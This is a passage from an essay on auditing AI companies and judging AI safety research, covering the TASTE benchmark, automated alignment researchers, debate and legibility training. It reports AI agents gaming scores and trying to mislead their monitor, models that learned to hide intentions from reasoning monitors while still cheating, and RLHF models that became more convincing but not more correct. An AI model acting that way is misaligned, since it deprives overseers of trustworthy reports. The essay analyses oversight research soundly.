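Someone other than the company could choose the evaluator, as in Gujarat. A regulator could keep a list of qualified teams and assign one to each company for a fixed term. An evaluator that published something unwelcome would still get its next assignment, so it would no longer have to choose between publishing now and being allowed to see more later. With only a handful of qualified teams, the regulator might well pick the team the company would have picked, but the company could not drop that team afterwards.

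An AI company would have to let in evaluators it had not chosen. Their security would be a serious concern, because an evaluator holding several companies' secrets would be a tempting target. METR, an outside evaluator, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems. The key only gave access to publicly available models, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

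Pooled fees would change less in AI than they did in Gujarat, because METR already refuses company money. They could still make the field bigger and less dependent on a few donors. If 200 evaluators each cost $500,000 a year (invented but plausible figures), the pool would need $100 million annually, which the companies could afford. But they might agree to keep a voluntary pool small, so a law would probably have to make the payments compulsory.

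Rotation means moving evaluators before they get too comfortable. Each move loses knowledge of the company, which takes a long time to build up because AI companies change so quickly. The New York Fed had this problem before JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office in 2012. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that examiners had seen the need to look at the unit responsible two years before the losses, but a reorganisation had scattered the people who knew about it. Rotating evaluators between AI companies also carries secrets between rivals, for example from Anthropic to OpenAI.

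Rechecks seem to offer the most benefit for the effort. A second team, with no ties to the first, would examine a sample of the unredacted evidence and report whether it reached the same conclusions. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, so rechecking a fifth of it might take five or six. Without publishing any secrets, the second team could state that it had seen the redacted material and whether it agreed that the material supported the finding. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has made the related point that repeatable tests matter alongside access. The main drawback is that a few more people would know the secrets, which Anthropic refused to accept when the British committee asked.

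A recheck would work best on things like test scores and training records, where a second reader can repeat the calculation. METR's guess that 80% of the acceleration came from AI is a judgement, and two competent teams might honestly disagree about it.

Companies can cancel any of these arrangements that are voluntary, but they can't cancel audits required by law. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes an Illinois act signed in July 2026, SB 315, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers. The audits start in 2028, which leaves about a year to train auditors. If there are too few, the work may go to big consultancies that can supply staff quickly but also do other business with the developers. For example, Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients.

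Much will depend on who selects the auditors, who pays them and whether anyone repeats their work. In Gujarat, the law already required plants to have an independent audit when their auditors were missing most of the violations.

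## Judging AI safety research when experts disagree

Researchers tested the pollution auditors in Gujarat by sending engineers to take some of the readings again. Nobody can check most judgements about AI safety research this way. If two specialists disagree about whether a study is worth doing, they can't settle it with an instrument or a program, and an outsider has only their opinions to go on.

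A kernel can check each step of a mathematical proof, but safety research often concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet. A study of how future models might evade monitoring could look pointless for years, and if it then helped to prevent a disaster, nobody would see the disaster it prevented. People also don't find out what a rejected proposal would have achieved. This makes safety research a subtle field in Nguyen's sense, with few track records for an outsider to consult. AI companies want their models to take over more of this research, so they need some way to tell whether a model judges it well.

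### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can predict which of two safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. An AI system being monitored can notice things its designers never told it, such as how long each reply takes, and one new proposal is to measure whether this helps the system evade its monitors.

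Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals, scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each expert label is one researcher's revised preference between two proposals. Baig and colleagues kept a label only if the researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

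Scores from the two researchers in the other discussion pair agreed with the labels 77% of the time, which gives an estimate of how well a human expert would do. Guessing would give 50% agreement, while the best of the 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time and the worst agreed about 41% of the time.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. If 19 people tossed coins for all 92 pairs, there would be about an even chance that the best of them got at least 55 right, which is 60%. This comparison is rough because the models resemble each other and the test averages several runs. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which suggests some real skill. But the other 18 models, including the later Claude Opus 5, all scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing.

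A model that reliably scored below chance would be useful, because someone could reverse its answers. It would have found a real difference between the proposals but habitually preferred the kind that experts dislike. Baig and colleagues found one such habit. The models dwelt on how well a proposal answered its question, although they had the same instructions as the researchers not to. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. Showing the models examples of the researchers' choices helped some models and not others. The models often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked, which is a way to predict experts' choices without judging the research.

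The test also can't distinguish a model with poor judgement from one whose judgement is better than the experts', because both would disagree with the labels. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) instead measured how well models design experiments when the problem is fixed and each attempt gets a score, so no expert had to judge whether the experiments were in good taste. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same result, although the margin of error was wide.

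### What 77% agreement is worth

Suppose a foundation has to choose between two safety proposals and asks an expert. How often will the expert be right? Agreement doesn't answer this directly, since two experts can agree and both be wrong. But if one proposal really is better, every expert picks it with probability p, and experts err independently, two of them will agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

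Setting this equal to 0.77 gives p ≈ 0.87. A panel of three that decides by majority vote is right if at least two members are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 95%. Other assumptions would change the answer a great deal.

| Assumption | One expert is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are always correct, and experts agree with them 77% of the time | 77% | 87% |
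| Experts are equally reliable, err independently and agree 77% of the time | 87% | 95% |
| The same, but they agree only 53% of the time | 62% | 68% |
| They agree 77% of the time, but on one pair in five they all share a false belief and choose wrongly | 66% | 74% |

Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed 53% of the time about proposals answering the same question (third row). That figure is probably a better guide to the foundation's problem than the 77%, which applies to pairs where someone was confident and saw a big difference. The 77% is also uncertain because it rests on 85 comparisons, many of them involving the same proposals. On an ordinary pair, one expert is only a little better than a coin flip at choosing the stronger proposal, and adding two more experts doesn't help much.

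It is also doubtful that the ten researchers' judgements were independent. All ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they may well have picked up the same assumptions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that errors in safety research tend to be correlated because studies share methods, human researchers share biases, and AI research agents share training data and sometimes weights. The last row of the table shows the effect of a shared blind spot, which readers could not detect from the agreement figure.

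The calculation assumes that one proposal really is better, which may not be true. Baig and colleagues reviewed recordings of the discussions and found that 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. A bigger panel or a second reading should fix these. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how future AI will behave, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. Two people who weigh those criteria differently can both be right by their own standards.

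Baig and colleagues credit discussion and filtering together with raising agreement to 68%. The rule about two-point gaps then raised it further. Discussion alone did not raise agreement with the other pair of researchers, which went from 53% to 49% across all levels of confidence, a drop small enough to be chance. Discussion may bring two researchers' views closer together without bringing them closer to anyone else's.

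The experts could probably have done better with more time. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which the timetable supports. The commenter thought this was too little for a considered opinion. A foundation deciding whether to fund a year's work would presumably spend longer on each proposal.

### Ten failures with a score

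Some safety work comes with a measurement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Public benchmarks already existed for all ten.

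Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure at once. An agent would read the earlier research, propose a way to train the model, and write a short paper about the method before seeing any results. A monitor, also Claude, checked the code for banned shortcuts. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it on each benchmark by

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

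If training raised a model's honesty rate from 40% to 70%, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The program combined results from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on one test and ignoring another. The program disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

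In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The paper reports that AI closed 85% of the gap for deception and humans closed 20%, but these figures compare the AI's best methods with the average human idea. The best acceptable human idea closed at least half the gap.

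The contest was also uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the one that scored highest. Because the scores were noisy, that method looks better than it is. However, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a company might reasonably prefer 150 attempts by AI even if a person with the same number of attempts would do better.

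Sceptics can check this result without trusting anyone's taste, because the code and benchmarks are public. Someone who thinks the agents' method for reducing deception is silly can train the same small model and see whether the score goes up, but the foundation's two proposals can't be tested this way.

### What the scores leave out

The agents also showed why someone has to check their scores. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, an agent built training data to imitate the benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor about what it was doing. None of the cheats became a reported method. But Claude did the research, approved the code and reviewed the suspected cheating, so the 2.4% includes only the cheating that Claude caught in its own work.

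*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of Chen and colleagues' paper, described the judge as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". The later version refers more modestly to benchmarks that people had specified in advance. This is an improvement, because fallible humans decided what the benchmarks should measure and may have overlooked a failure altogether. Chen and colleagues warn that some dangerous behaviour may be too new or rare to have a benchmark, and that some may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each test slow and expensive.

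frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls the measurable kind "number-go-up tasks" and thinks companies should hand more of them to AI. People would still have to decide which numbers matter, but would have more time to do it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* gives less cheerful evidence from three projects at Arcadia Impact. Models often raised the score while missing the spirit of the task. Each run left a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read through them often came away with the wrong impression of what had happened.

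A company might combine many such results into a safety case, an argument that a particular system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the case could be catastrophically misleading even if no AI had tried to sabotage it. Even if every study in it were correct, the company could misjudge how much the studies' errors overlap.

### Two AIs before a weaker judge

One response is to help non-experts judge for themselves. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and a judge who knows less than either picks a winner. Training rewards the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so the best way to win is to tell the truth.

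Suppose two systems disagree about the total of a ledger with 1,000 entries, and a schoolteacher has time to check only one entry. She asks the system defending the total for the sum of each half. The other system picks the half to dispute. They split that half in the same way, and after ten rounds the dispute is down to a single entry, which she looks up to settle it.

Akbir Khan and others tested a simpler form of debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters had read a long story, and the judges answered questions about it without seeing the text. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate,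 which is encouraging because it could easily have made them less accurate.

But the judges in this experiment could have understood the text if they had seen it, so a verified quotation gave them reliable evidence. The teacher could read an entire safety proposal and still not know whether it was any good. Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind studied both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). AI judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see. On mathematics, coding and logic questions, where everybody saw the same material, the results were mixed.

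Later experiments with people also had mixed results. In 2025 Salman Rahman and others asked people to assess claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and found that two opposing AI advisers improved accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points over one adviser. In *Confirmation bias*, published the same year by Gabriel Recchia and others, people checked answers from a model they knew was usually right. The methods tested gave no overall advantage, though showing arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. When participants searched online, they became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

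Oversight may also fail when the AI is much more capable than its overseer. Joshua Engels and others modeled oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They measured ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points behind is expected to score about one point in eleven games. They estimated that oversight across a 400-point gap would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game and about 10% of the time in a game about finding hidden flaws in code.

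The ledger example works because the honest system can always say which half is wrong. But in 2020 Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, and Christiano described arguments that are too tangled for this. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the bad step, so the judge sees only a vague objection to a detailed case. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy. They proved that an honest debater can win a modified debate without doing vastly more work than a dishonest one, provided that the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in how likely each step is. Many arguments about future AI may not meet that condition.

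### Explanations a weaker checker can follow

Another approach is to train an AI system to explain itself in a way a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, who later worked on the study of ten failures, led an early experiment at OpenAI, published as *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model solved school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one judged whether each solution was correct. Some rounds of training rewarded the large model for correct solutions that the small one accepted, and others rewarded it for wrong solutions that the small one accepted. The small model then trained on both kinds and became harder to fool.

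People with little time to read also became better at judging the solutions. By contrast, when the large model was trained only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many mistakes in checking its heavily optimised solutions. But training for legibility improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone, and a company racing its rivals might not accept the smaller gain.

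Rewarding a model for convincing people can do harm if the checker isn't also trained to resist being misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and others trained models on human approval. The models got no better at the tasks but became more convincing. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming.

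AI checkers can have the same effect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI (2025) used a weaker model to read a stronger model's written reasoning, and the weaker model caught a good deal of cheating. When they penalised the stronger model for reasoning that looked bad, it eventually learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning but kept cheating. The eight attempts to mislead the monitor in the ten-failures study are a milder example of this, and they arose without that training.

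### A wider circle, or a different expert?

Supporters of these methods can fairly say that outsiders need to decide only once whether to trust a procedure, but must decide again for every expert. Researchers can test debate on questions with known answers, publish how often judges were right, and let others repeat the experiment. AI could do much of this testing. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith suggests using automated researchers for it, because researchers can measure whether an oversight method works on a known problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues have already reported that AI agents beat human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

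If the tests go well, judges will no longer have to come from the small group that writes the proposals. Doctors, engineers or accountants could judge them, and would be less likely to share that group's assumptions. Debate looks well suited to some of the disagreements in TASTE. If an expert has misread a proposal or missed an earlier paper, an opponent can point to the passage or the paper for the judge to check.

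Critics can reply that somebody still writes the question, chooses the two answers, trains the debaters and decides what evidence they may use. Suppose a company holds a debate about which of two monitoring systems to install before it releases a model. Both debaters might be honest and the judge might choose correctly, but nobody would have argued against the release. A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compares this to aircraft that flew into the ground while the autopilot worked as specified. The commenter says that engineers kept measuring whether the automation met its specification, and only outside specialists in human error asked whether that was the right thing to measure.

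The critics also have a good objection to the published tests. A success rate on known questions applies to safety research only if judges do about as well on questions nobody knows the answer to, and nobody can check that directly. A proof checker doesn't have this problem because it applies the same rules to every theorem, but a debater that has become much cleverer than its judge may use tricks that no earlier test included.

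I think supporters of debate are right about disputes that end in something the judge can inspect, such as a quotation, a sum or an experiment that someone can rerun, but critics are right about most other disputes. When two experts disagree about how future models will behave, a debate can lay out their reasons but can't give the judge something she can inspect to settle the question. She will probably trust whichever side sounds better, a problem Goldman warned about long before AIs took part in such debates.

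Experts also disagree about priorities, such as whether to prefer a safe, modest study to a risky one that might matter more. That choice depends partly on values, on which safety researchers have no special authority, so an informed member of the public could reasonably overrule them.

The power of whoever designs the procedure is easier to reduce. Outsiders could write the questions and allow "neither" as an answer, and a rival company could supply one of the debaters. Outsiders could also secretly add proposals in which they had planted serious flaws, then publish how many the judges caught. This would be the closest equivalent to sending an engineer to take the reading again, though it would measure only how well judges find the kinds of flaw someone thought to plant.
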